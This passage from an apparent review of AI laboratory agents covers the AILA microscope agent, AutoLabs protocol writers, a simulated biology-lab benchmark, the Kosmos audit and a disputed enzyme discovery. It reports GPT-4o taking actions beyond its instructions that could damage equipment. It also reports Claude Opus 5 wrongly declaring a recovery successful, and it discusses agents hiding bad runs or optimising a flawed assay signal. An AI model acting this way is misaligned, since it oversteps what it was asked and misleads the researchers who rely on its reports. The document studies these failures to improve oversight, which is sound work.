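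The evidence that two specialised agents work better than one is weaker. On a subset of ten tasks, GPT-4o scored 70% with AILA's usual design and 58% when a single agent had all the tools. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the gap amounts to three or four trials. Chance could easily produce that gap, particularly since the three attempts at each task are not independent. Each of the other models did about equally well with either design.

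The wording of the instructions also affected GPT-4o's performance. The researchers tried five versions of the system prompt for an experiment that measured friction at six forces. GPT-4o completed the whole experiment with some versions and only part of it with others, and it was more reliable when the prompt was detailed. A success rate measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to a laboratory that words its requests differently.

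### More than the instruction asked for

GPT-4o did not follow its instructions in 5.7% of its trials, or about 17 of 300. In one trial, it was asked only to change the cantilever but also moved the tip, which could have caused damage. In another, it was asked to take an image and calculate the friction but carried out extra steps. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the model may be acting from memory instead of following the request. They saw it in other models too.

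In some runs the final answer was still correct, so a test that marked only the answers would have passed those runs. The extra actions matter for the execution claim because a sample that the tip has touched again may no longer be in the state the record describes.

The team responded by removing the documentation for risky operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and leaving those operations to trained people. They also barred AILA from installing software, and the restriction worked when they tested it by asking AILA to install some. Hiding a command's documentation makes an agent less likely to use the command, but disabling the command would be safer.

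In one of its longer demonstrations, AILA tuned the feedback system over 45 images of a calibration grid. It judged each setting by how closely the forward and backward scans matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose from between 0.39 and 0.77 in the first images to above 0.81. A close match shows that the tip followed the surface consistently, but it is only partial evidence that the images are accurate, because a blunt tip would broaden every feature in both scans. Comparing the grid's measured spacing with its known spacing would be a better test of accuracy.

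### Twenty versions of a protocol writer

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write correct instructions for a robot. The system, built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a typed description of an experiment into a protocol for Big Kahuna, a liquid-handling robot. A language model writes the steps in a simple fixed format. Ordinary code then converts them into the robot's file format, because the team found this more reliable than having a language model do the conversion.

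An expert wrote a reference protocol for each of five experiments:

| Experiment | Task | Steps in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight naphthalene samples for calibrating an instrument | 6 |
| 2 | Battery electrolytes made from three lithium salts | 11 |
| 3 | Imine syntheses with different amounts of ammonia | 17 |
| 4 | Ester syntheses, with diluted samples on a second plate | 21 |
| 5 | Ester syntheses with six reaction times | 15 |

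The team compared 20 configurations and ran each one ten times. Each configuration used either a single agent or a supervisor with five specialised agents. The agents had no extras, calculation tools alone, or calculation tools plus one of two kinds of self-check. They ran on either GPT-4o or o3-mini, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. These options combine to give 16 configurations. In the other four, only one of the specialised agents ran on o3-mini. Whenever an agent asked a question, software told it to use its best judgement and proceed.

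The first measure was whether the protocol had the right steps. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's steps that are in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference steps that the agent included. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The second measure was the normalised error in the amounts of each chemical in each vial:

nRMSE = √[average of (x_agent − x_ref)²] / (largest x_ref − smallest x_ref)

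Here x_agent is the amount in the agent's protocol and x_ref is the amount in the reference.

The biggest improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model, which reduced the error in the amounts by 75% for single agents and by 83% for groups of agents. Experiment 2 shows why, since GPT-4o tended to treat one ingredient, ethylene carbonate, as pure when it came as a 1% solution. A 500-microlitre sample with 0.2% ethylene carbonate needs 1 microlitre of the pure substance, or 100 microlitres of the solution. Adding only 1 microlitre of the solution gives a hundredth of the intended amount.

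A group of o3-mini agents with tools and guided self-checks produced the most accurate amounts, with an average nRMSE of about 0.03. The single-agent version of the same configuration had the best F1 score, about 0.87. Groups in which every agent used o3-mini had lower F1 scores than groups in which only one did (0.80 against 0.86), mostly because they added water in several steps, which is inefficient but doesn't spoil the chemistry.

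A protocol can score well on these measures and still contain serious mistakes. If a protocol for experiment 3 contained 16 of the 17 reference steps and nothing else, its F1 score would be 0.97, even if the missing step was the one that heats the reaction. The nRMSE, which measures error in the amounts, can also be low when one amount is badly wrong. In experiment 4, each vial needs 100 microlitres of a catalyst solution and up to about 1,500 microlitres of water. An agent that added only a tenth of the catalyst solution would be wrong by 90 microlitres in every vial. The nRMSE would still be about 0.03 or less, similar to the best configuration's average, because it divides the error by the range of all the amounts. The F1 score would be perfect.

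### Guided and unguided self-checks

In a guided self-check, the model works through a list of mistakes that language models often make in these protocols, with a separate prompt to find and correct each one. For example, it checks whether the protocol uses the right arrangement of vials and whether each chemical has its own step. In an unguided self-check, the model receives the original instructions, the whole conversation and the finished protocol, and looks for any mistake. It can revise the protocol up to five times and stops early if it finds nothing to change.

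According to R&D World, guided checks did more to correct the steps, while unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts. This is plausible, because the guided list covers items such as units, delays and transfers between plates, whereas finding a wrong amount may require working through the whole recipe again. Unguided checks sometimes added unnecessary water steps, but among the groups in which only one agent used o3-mini, the one with guided checks stood out for adding extra water.

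Both kinds of self-check have the same weakness as ChemCrow's GPT-4 grader. A model that got the 1% solution wrong when it wrote the protocol may make the same mistake when it checks. An unguided check also ends when the model judges the protocol acceptable, which isn't evidence that the protocol is correct.

Ordinary code could catch some of these errors independently. For example, every reaction vial in experiment 4 should hold 2 millilitres, so a short program could add up the volumes and reject any protocol with a different total. AutoLabs' calculation tools already take molecular weights from a database rather than from the model's memory. But Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies mainly on written instructions to keep the agents within the robot's limits, which can't guarantee compliance.

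### Why a person still approves the protocol

The self-checks reduced the common errors, but protocols still sometimes left out heating or stirring, used the wrong units or miscalculated volumes. The problems were worse in long conversations, because the models lost track of their original instructions. The team therefore still had a person verify the protocol before the robot ran it.

Human review helped only when the person knew the equipment. R&D World reports that results improved considerably when an expert systems engineer worked with AutoLabs. Even the expert missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands, cap settings on the wrong plate and an unwanted delay that prevented a timed experiment from working. When non-experts answered AutoLabs' questions, the protocols were less accurate than when software told the agent to use its own judgement. A wrong answer can be worse than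 none because the agent builds the rest of the protocol on it.

The robot ran two of the five experiments in full. The final version's instruction files loaded every time for experiments 1 to 4 and had occasional problems for experiment 5. A file that loads can still contain the wrong amounts, and a complete run doesn't show that the reaction gave the intended product.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a survey, describes AutoLabs as part of a shift in the field's main question, from whether a language model can operate a robot to whether the whole system can catch errors before they reach an experiment. AutoLabs is useful evidence on the second question, though it covers only one robot in one laboratory and two models that newer ones have since surpassed.

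### Replacing the laboratory with a simulator

Collecting enough trials on real hardware is difficult. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robotic system that weighed solids and performed titrations, adding one solution to another until a reaction was complete. It ran for up to eight hours without human intervention. This is good evidence of what the system can do, but the length of the longest run doesn't show how many attempts would go equally well. *ChemWorld* (2026), which presents a simulated chemical environment for testing agents, notes that samples, access to instruments and waiting times limit how often researchers can repeat a physical experiment under matched conditions.

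For this reason, benchmark designers often use a surrogate for the laboratory, such as a table of past results or a simulator. Coscientist's optimisation test used a table of recorded yields. A simulator instead calculates what happens after each action, so an agent can make a mistake, see the effects and try to recover.

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator of this kind. Its benchmark has 11 types of task, including work in an automated biology laboratory. This laboratory exists only in software, although the paper's abstract refers to real physical environments. It has two robotic arms, one for pipetting and one for moving plates between instruments. The agent receives a scientific goal, such as preparing wells for a drug screen, and chooses one operation at a time.

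The simulator records what is in every container but doesn't show this record to the agent, which has to rely on camera images, instrument screens and simulated readings. It also introduces faults without warning the agent. An object may block the camera, a pipette tip may be missing, an instrument may drift, or an action may only partly work. Before each operation, software checks the volumes, the state of the tip, the risk of contamination and whether the agent's last observation is recent enough.

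After an uncertain step, the agent has to check the result before it retries. Suppose it orders the robot to dispense 50 microlitres and only 30 reach the well. If it assumes the step worked, the well is left 20 microlitres short. If it assumes the step failed and repeats it, the well ends up with 80. An agent that checks the liquid level can tell that it needs to add about 20.

### Scores for current models

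Dai and colleagues tested current models with several harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools, manage its context and carry out its commands. The table gives the three main models' average scores, out of 100, in the biology laboratory. A dash means the main results don't include that combination.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 72.3 | – | – |
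| Codex CLI | – | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Pi | 82.2 | 81.4 | 59.0 |
| Hermes | 77.9 | 85.2 | – |
| Factory Droid | 69.4 | 68.0 | – |

The harness affected scores at least as much as the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points more with Hermes than with Factory Droid, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 15 points more with Codex CLI than with Pi. This fits Zhu and Cai's argument that such results should be attributed to the whole system, including its software and environment, and not to the model alone.

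Small differences in the table mean little, because each combination was tested on only 10 to 30 cases per task. If, for illustration, scores varied by 20 points from case to case, the difference between two averages of 20 cases would be uncertain by about 6 points. A gap of 17 points would then probably be real, but the 3-point gap between the two highest scores could easily be due to chance.

The score combines six weighted measures, so a score of 85 doesn't mean that 85% of the experiments worked. Getting the right liquids into the right wells counts for 30%, checking the state with the cameras for 20%, recovering from faults for 15%, using few actions and materials for 15%, working safely for 10%, and turning plans into valid commands for 10%. An agent that met only half of its liquid goals but did everything else perfectly would score 85, and one that met none of them could in principle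 score 70. Dai and colleagues also define a strict pass, which requires every liquid goal to be met with no safety violation or unresolved uncertainty. The share of strict passes would be more useful to a laboratory deciding whether to let an agent run unsupervised, but their main results give the weighted score.

### What the simulator can score and what it omits

A simulator stores the true contents of every well, so an evaluator can compare them with the agent's account. A real laboratory would have to measure the wells, and each measurement has errors. In a LEGO assembly task from the same benchmark, the supporting bricks had moved by about 7 centimetres, yet Claude Opus 5 declared its recovery successful and planned to place the next piece at the old position. The evaluator could identify the error exactly because it had the position of every brick.

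The simulator also avoids Duhem's problem of knowing what to blame when an experiment fails. The researchers chose the fault themselves, so they can count how often the agent finds it.

Researchers can also compare two agents more precisely by giving them exactly the same starting conditions and faults. In the example with an uncertainty of 6 points, suppose the two agents usually found the same cases hard, so that their scores had a correlation of 0.8. Using the same 20 cases for both would then reduce the uncertainty to about 3 points. A chemist can't do this with real samples, because they differ slightly each time an experiment is prepared.

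But a simulator leaves out any fault its designers didn't think of. Real liquids evaporate and foam, reagents decompose, and residues build up in tubing. Real instruments may also fail to indicate that a step was uncertain, as with the air bubble in Coscientist's caffeine sample.

A high score in a simulator therefore justifies testing an agent on real equipment but doesn't replace that test. Researchers could check how well the scores transfer by running the same agents on matching tasks in both settings and comparing the rankings. AILA's results suggest the rankings might differ, since the model that was best at answering questions was not the best at operating the microscope.

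### Three designs against the five claims

The three studies test different parts of what a laboratory agent claims.

| Claim | AILA's microscope | AutoLabs' protocols | Simulated biology laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Tested with logs, settings and images | Two of five experiments fully executed; the scores compare written steps | Tested against the simulator's record, including hidden faults |
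| Reading | Calculations tested; the accuracy of the scans much less so | Not tested by the scores | Depends on simulated readings |
| Identity | A few demonstrations | Not tested | The simulator already holds the contents |
| Novelty | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mechanism | Not tested | Not tested | Not part of the score |

AILA's identity claims came from its demonstrations. In one, it estimated the number of layers in a flake of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by comparing the flake's height with the known thickness of a layer. In another, it inferred what kind of tool had made a dent in glass from the dent's shape. Mandal and colleagues report that its conclusions were similar to those of human experts. Each demonstration covers one case, so neither gives an error rate. Testing AILA on a set of flakes whose layers had already been counted by another method would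 give one.

None of the designs tests novelty, and benchmarks are poorly suited to it because graders need to know the answers in advance. Mechanism would be easier to test. Researchers could program a simulator with a hidden reaction pathway, let the agent choose the experiments, and grade both its explanation and whether its experiments ruled out the alternatives. This would measure whether an agent can find a mechanism that somebody has already described, but a real reaction may follow one that nobody has thought of.

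## When the agent's account departs from the measurement

Unlike a benchmark grader, nobody in a working laboratory knows the right answer in advance. Ding and colleagues describe how a language model can run a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and attach an explanation that nothing supports. The assay shows only that the result occurred, so the experiment itself does not expose the unsupported explanation.

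An agent can also misread its data, leave out the runs that went badly, or raise the measured number without getting closer to the goal. Physical laboratories have documented cases of misreading and wrong explanations, but there is much less evidence of agents leaving out bad runs or raising the number in this way.

A-Lab's software misread some of its measurements. It reported 40 successes, but when the team refitted the diffraction patterns by hand, four of those were inconclusive. Misreading is the easiest of these problems to fix, because anyone with the original scan can analyse it again.

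### A correct prediction with the wrong reason

The yeast system at Chalmers comes closest to the case that Ding and colleagues describe. It correctly predicted that glutamate would make yeast less resistant to spermine, but its explanation required glutamate to build up inside the cells, and measurements showed that it did not. A physical loop can therefore show that an explanation is wrong if it measures one of the steps in that explanation. Most loops measure only the final outcome. This was true of the GPT-5 protein campaign, so its explanation of spermidine's effect was not tested.

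More data of the same kind doesn't help. For two competing explanations, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | first explanation) / P(result | second explanation)

In the Chan–Lam screen, TEMPO might protect the boronic acid or it might speed up the coupling. If the pattern the chemists saw was 90% likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even after 10,000 reactions. Suppose someone then heats the boronic acid with copper and TEMPO but no sulfonamide. If the acid has a 90% chance of decaying more slowly under the protection explanation and a 20% chance under the coupling explanation, then seeing slower decay moves even odds to 4.5 to 1 in favor of protection.

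### The Kosmos audit

Few studies measure how often an agent's interpretations are wrong. *Kosmos* (2025) does, in an audit of the Kosmos system built by Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and an open-ended aim. Its agents analyse the data, search the literature and propose hypotheses for up to 12 hours, then write a report. Kosmos ran no new experiments, so the audit covers its interpretations of existing data, not the data themselves.

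Independent scientists judged 102 statements from three of these reports and found 79.4% accurate. They scored three kinds of statement separately:

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Equivalent count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis, which combines findings into an interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

For a data statement, raters had to attempt the analysis independently in Python and submit their code. The numbers did not have to match exactly, as long as the new analysis supported the statement's central idea. For a literature statement, raters checked whether published work supported it. They could also answer "unsure", for example if a statement was ambiguous or left out key information.

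The drop for synthesis fits the warning from Ding and colleagues, but the sample is small. With 11 correct out of 19, the true rate could be from about a third to about four-fifths, and statements from the same report may share errors, which widens the range. Some of the drop may also come from how hard synthesis is to grade, because judging whether an interpretation is sound gives a less firm answer than rerunning an analysis.

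Even a successful rerun shows only that the pattern is in the dataset. If a mislabelled sample or a faulty instrument produced the pattern, the original analysis and the rerun will both find it. In a laboratory that runs its own experiments, those errors would add to the ones the audit counted.

### Leaving out the bad runs

Suppose an additive has no effect on a reaction. An agent compares one well that contains it with one that doesn't, and repeats the comparison many times. Each well has 5 percentage points of random noise, so the difference between two wells has a standard deviation σ of about 7.1 points. Over all the comparisons the difference averages zero. If the agent reports only the comparisons that the additive won, and the noise follows the bell curve, the average reported gain is

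σ × √(2/π) ≈ 5.6 points

Running more comparisons makes this false gain look more certain without making it any smaller.

Agents sometimes have good reasons to leave out a result. In Liu and colleagues' dye campaign, the agent flagged two wells as possible failed transfers, and averaging them in would have been a mistake. The reason for excluding a result should not depend on its value. Dropping every well without a peak for the internal standard is fairly safe, because the amount of standard doesn't depend on how much dye formed, but a rule that drops wells with "implausibly low" yields would also remove reactions that really failed. People can write the first kind of rule into the software before the campaign begins.

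No report on the physical campaigns from Coscientist to Maria describes an agent that hid its bad runs. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since the published runs don't show what was left out. The two plate totals in the GPT-5 protein study differ by about a hundred. That doesn't mean anyone concealed anything, but a reader can't tell what the extra plates showed.

One reason to distrust a paper written by an agent, according to Ding and colleagues, is that its results may have been picked afterwards from many attempts. Their survey records whether the method of selecting results was disclosed for each system. A second person repeated some of these classifications and agreed with the first less often on selection than on simpler matters, such as whether the code was public. Papers can be so vague about selection that two careful readers disagree on whether they disclose it.

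### Compounds that glow by themselves

An optimisation loop can also go wrong even when every reading is accurate and the agent reports all of them. Ding and colleagues note that, in laboratories that optimise materials, the loop establishes that a sample has a certain measured property but doesn't test whether that property represents the one people care about.

A fluorescence assay shows how this happens. To measure how fast an enzyme works, chemists can give it a molecule that starts to glow once the enzyme cuts it. More glow then means more cutting. Suppose an agent is looking for a compound that makes the enzyme work faster. The detector's reading is roughly

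F = αP + βC + background

where P is the amount of cut product, C is the concentration of the added compound, and α and β are how brightly each of them glows at the detector's wavelength. The agent wants a large P, but a large β raises F just as well.

In an invented example, a plate holds 96 compounds. Their effects on the enzyme vary with a standard deviation of 5 units, and their own glow varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, the compound with the highest reading will on average be about 28 units above the mean. Less than 6 of those units come from its effect on the enzyme. The rest comes from its glow, which repeating the measurement won't remove.

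A closed loop can make this worse with each round. If the agent designs its next 96 compounds as variants of the top scorer, they are likely to inherit the part of the molecule that glows. The brightest variant scores highest again, and the search gradually becomes a search for dyes. The agent's record would show steady improvement and a chemical feature shared by all the best compounds. A language model could easily use that record to write a convincing account of how the feature activates the enzyme.

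Two further measurements would expose the problem. One is to run each compound without the enzyme, and the other is to use an assay that doesn't rely on light, such as measuring the cut product by mass spectrometry. The table gives invented results for three compounds, with the untreated enzyme set to 100 and the background subtracted.

| Compound added | Glow with enzyme | Glow without enzyme | Product by mass spectrometry |
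|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| X | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Y | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Z | 90 | 0 | 150 |

X has the highest reading but does nothing to the enzyme, and the test without enzyme is enough to show this. Z is a real activator, but it also absorbs 40% of the product's light, so it looks like a weak inhibitor in the fluorescence assay. Only the second assay, mass spectrometry, shows that Z works. Mass spectrometry can also mislead, since some compounds interfere with how the product turns into ions, but there is no particular reason to expect the same compound to cause both faults.

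If the laboratory runs the second assay only on the compound it finally selects, it may not learn until after ten rounds that the search went wrong in the first. Testing the best few compounds in every round costs little and lets the planner change direction.

None of the campaigns from Coscientist to Maria includes a documented case of an agent exploiting its assay in this way, but an older search on real hardware did something similar. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm tested its designs on a physical circuit board. Some of the circuits that scored well worked as radios, picking up signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating by themselves.

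### A disputed enzyme system

An agent's account can also be wrong about what other people already knew. Many of the materials that A-Lab claimed were new had already been reported in publications, and the AI system in the Google–Molecule.one study misread some of the papers it cited. Careful reading of the published work can correct both kinds of error. A dispute that began in September 2026 is harder to resolve because the earlier work was unpublished.

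On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The company says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long run of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

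*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. The agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent found ART while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, and wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye".

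People did the laboratory work. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they put the repeated DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and found that it produced short RNA molecules. The same kind of RNA appeared in data other researchers had published in 2022 from infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Constantin reports that it made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA in those bacteria 15 minutes after infection.

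These measurements are good evidence that cells read the repeats out as separate short RNAs, but the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. The geneticist Aaron Engelhart replied that the results neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain what is happening, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting. In this case a person put forward the untested mechanism, though he labeled it a suspicion.

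Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, challenged the claim that the discovery was new. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and he and his colleagues had studied them for four years, calling them "jumbotrons". They had used Claude for much of that time and had given it a draft of Mestre's dissertation, a manuscript about the enzymes and an unpublished analysis of the same 2022 data. Reporters reviewed messages and figures documenting the work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

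Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any published work describing the ART system, that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre's group had published nothing on the enzymes, so Anthropic's reply and his account of his research can both be true.

However, Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described one such enzyme and the non-coding DNA beside it. Anthropic presents three steps as new: recognising the repeats, linking them to the partner gene and proposing that the three parts form a family. Mestre says his group had recognised the repeats more than a year earlier. A company he advised also filed a patent application in 2023 that covered the enzymes. Patent applications usually become public after about 18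 months, so an agent might have been able to find this one, although the application may not mention the repeats.

There is strong evidence that the Copenhagen group knew about the system first, but only weak evidence that Claude learned of it from them. Mestre told CNN that he could not demonstrate that Claude had, and that he now thought it more plausible that human direction and prior knowledge had shaped the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein likewise noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from, but did not describe the exact prompts.

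*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report from Anthropic by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives some evidence on the other side. It reports that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly from the DNA, and it traces this ability to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This helps explain how the agent noticed the pattern once it was looking at that stretch of DNA, but it can't show whether the training data had made the model more likely to look there or to treat what it found as important.

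Rerunning the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his drafts would be informative if that model found ART, but a failure might only mean that older models are weaker. A fairer test would use several unpublished systems known only to laboratories that have never used Claude, and count how many the agents find.

Laboratory measurements can't show who found the short RNAs first, because the RNAs would look the same either way. Ding and colleagues coded 24 working research systems, and only 38% had a reported method for checking novelty. Even a thorough literature search would have missed an unpublished manuscript.

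### Training a model on laboratory results

In the Chan–Lam and protein campaigns, the language model received new results as text, and its parameters did not change. Some companies want to train models on experimental outcomes. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google researchers, announced in 2025 that it would build automated laboratories and use their results as the training signal. Lila Sciences announced a similar combination of AI models and automated laboratories, which it calls AI Science Factories.

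These announcements describe plans and facilities. To show that the method works, a company would have to test the same model on new kinds of experiment before and after such training, and publish the results. It would also have to test a model given extra training on existing literature with the same amount of computing, since any extra training might help.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model proposes several experiments, the laboratory runs them, and each one receives a reward, such as its yield. Training makes a proposal more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. A furnace or an incubator takes hours, whereas a program can mark thousands of mathematics answers in minutes. A-Lab averaged roughly 4.5 samples a day. If one training step needed 512 results, a number chosen for illustration, A-Lab would take nearly four months to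 supply them. The 5,088 reactions in Maria's first round would be enough for about ten steps.

Noise makes each result less useful. Suppose one style of proposal gives a yield d points higher than another, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

readings of each style. With 5 points of noise and a true difference of 2 points, that is about 98 readings each. For a difference of 1 point, it is about 390. Training can make use of differences too small to pass a significance test, but it also partly follows the noise, and it needs more data to average that out.

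Yes-or-no rewards also often go to the wrong candidates when successes are rare. In the earlier screening example, where only 5% of candidates work, about half of all rewards would go to candidates that don't. A clogged pipette causes the opposite error, in which a good proposal gets a reward of zero.

Bias does more lasting damage than noise. An ordinary search that favours glowing compounds produces one bad list, but a model trained on the same readings may learn to favour glowing molecules in general and keep doing so in later projects, where nobody is looking for the bias.

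Laboratories can get more from each experiment by training agents on the whole measurement instead of a single score. A chromatogram shows by-products and leftover starting material as well as the yield, so a failed reaction still provides information. Laboratories can also train agents on a surrogate for the experiment first and save the real equipment for checking. But an agent that searches hard for high scores is likely to find the unfamiliar cases where a learned surrogate is wrong. Ding and colleagues suggest using validated laboratory results as the reference for agents that work only in software, which would require far fewer experiments than running every training trial in the laboratory.

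A reward for yield also does nothing to improve explanations. Ding and colleagues observe that a software benchmark gives the same score to an agent that reasoned well and to one that found the answer by luck. Similarly, a model that proposes good conditions for a bad reason gets the full reward for yield, and if its answer included the reason, training makes it more likely to give that reason again. One remedy would be to choose experiments for which rival explanations predict different results, have the model predict the results in advance, and reward accurate predictions. Those experiments would often have poor yields, so a laboratory would have to use some of its limited capacity on reactions that nobody would run to make the product.

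## Repetition, second methods and open records

Biased readings pass their error on to any model trained on them and to any chemist who follows an agent's best recipe. Finding such errors usually takes someone outside the experimental loop, such as the critics who refitted A-Lab's diffraction patterns or the chemists who repeated some Chan–Lam couplings at the bench. An outside check can't expose errors it shares with the original experiment.

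| Check | What it mainly tests | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat on the same machine | Random error | Wrong calibration, a bad stock solution, a mistake in the protocol |
| Different instrument, same sample | Identity | A contaminated or mislabelled sample, or a difference that neither instrument detects |
| Person repeats the work by hand | Dependence on the robot | Faults in the chemicals, the assay or the room that both share |
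| Another laboratory repeats the work | Hidden local conditions | A flaw in the shared protocol, analysis code or type of instrument |

Like controls and calibration, these checks do little for claims of novelty or mechanism.

### What counts as a repeat

Researchers can repeat the analysis, the measurement or the whole preparation, and each tests more than the one before. The drug-finding system Robin has an analysis agent, Finch, that can reach different results from the same data and prompt. *Robin* (2025) describes running Finch ten times and combining the answers. This evens out some of the agent's randomness, but all ten analyses start from the same files, so they could all agree and still be wrong if a sample was mislabelled.

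*Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) shows that repeated preparations can vary much more than repeated measurements of the same sample. Its robot mixes coloured liquids and measures their colour with a camera, on a standard scale where a difference of about 1 unit is barely visible. Readings of the same well had a standard deviation of at most 0.15 units between camera frames. When the robot prepared one green recipe in ten wells, two wells typically differed by 1.3 units, and the most different pair differed by 5.1.

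Two of the robot's three search campaigns used a tolerance of 2.0 units. With that tolerance, one of the nine repeats of the green recipe would not have matched the colour of the first well, despite using the same recipe. A planner that saw only that repeat might have discarded a correct recipe.

After a campaign to make gold particles about 5 nanometres across, the laboratory in *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) repeated the whole preparation from experiment 41 with the same settings and got a broadly similar scattering pattern. One repeat makes a complete fluke unlikely, but it isn't enough to estimate how much the particles vary. The paper distinguishes repeatability (consistent results on one set-up) from reproducibility (consistent results on different set-ups), and this experiment tested only repeatability.

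### Two instruments, one decision

*Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory at the University of Liverpool where a machine carried out reactions and mobile robots took samples to two instruments. One was a mass spectrometer and the other was an NMR spectrometer, which is sensitive to how a molecule's atoms are arranged. Chemists chose the reactions and set the pass criteria in advance. The system then used fixed rules, not a language model, to pass or fail each reaction on each instrument, and only reactions that passed on both went on to the next step.

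The first task was to make six ureas and thioureas, small molecules useful as starting points for drug chemistry. A reaction passed the NMR test if its spectrum differed enough from the combined spectra of the starting materials. It passed the mass test if one of the main peaks had the expected mass. NMR therefore showed that something had changed, and mass spectrometry showed that the change fitted the intended product. Five of the six reactions passed both tests, and all five passed again when the machine repeated them on a larger scale.

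In the second task, the team wanted molecules that assemble themselves around metal ions into structures that might hold a smaller "guest" molecule, but did not specify which structure should form. The researchers calculated 1,110 mass-to-charge values that plausible structures could produce. A peak could easily match one of so many values by chance, so the rule required at least two differently charged ions from the same structure. The NMR rule required about as many peaks as the starting materials had together, but in new positions, which suggests one symmetrical product rather than a mixture.

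Each test let through false positives when used alone. Only 2 of the 18 combinations passed both. The machine repeated both syntheses six times, checked the repeats against the originals, and then added six possible guests. Three appeared to bind inside one structure, a cage, and none bound to the other. Both structures were already known, which makes the identifications more believable but also means the run rediscovered them.

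### Good reactions that the rule rejects

As in the earlier screening example, two independent tests let through far fewer false positives than one, but they also reject more good reactions. If the tests' errors are independent and they wrongly fail shares r₁ and r₂ of the good reactions, then

good reactions that fail = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

The table applies this to an invented screen of 100 reactions, 10 of them good. Each test wrongly passes 20% of the bad reactions and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones.

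| Rule | Good reactions kept, of 10 | Bad reactions kept, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Both tests must pass | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Either test may pass | 9.9 | 32.4 |

Adding a second test raises the share of kept reactions that are good from a third to more than two-thirds, but the laboratory loses about one extra good reaction.

Dai and colleagues report one possible false rejection. Reaction 9 in the second task passed the NMR test but failed the mass test because none of its ions matched the chemists' list. It may have produced a real structure that the chemists hadn't thought to include, or a mixture that happened to have the right number of NMR peaks. The team tried to grow crystals of the product by hand for X-ray analysis but failed, so its structure is still unknown.

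One doubtful case doesn't give an error rate, and the article reports none. But the team kept the spectra of every failed reaction, so a laboratory could estimate the rate by fully analysing a random sample of the rejects. Asking a chemist to settle every disagreement between the instruments would take a lot of work. In the invented screen, the tests would disagree about 31 reactions, and fewer than two of those would be good. The extra checking may still be worthwhile for a team that hopes to find something new, since an unexpected product is the kind most likely to fail a rule written in advance.

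The best evidence for the value of the second method comes from a step where the software relied on only one. The final products of the first task gave NMR spectra too crowded for the small benchtop instrument, so the software used mass spectrometry alone to decide whether they passed. In one reaction, the intended molecule had formed an extra ring, which changed its structure but not its mass, and neither the mass spectrum nor the chromatogram could distinguish it from the target. A person noticed the difference in the NMR data, which the machine had recorded but not used, and X-ray analysis of a crystal confirmed it.

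### Other hands and other laboratories

When a person repeats a robot's experiment by hand, the result doesn't depend on how the robot mixes or on residue that its tubing carries from one sample to the next. But if the person uses the robot's stock solutions, any fault in them carries over to the repeat. People also tend to stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they expected. A laboratory can prevent this by hiding which sample is which until the analysis is finished.

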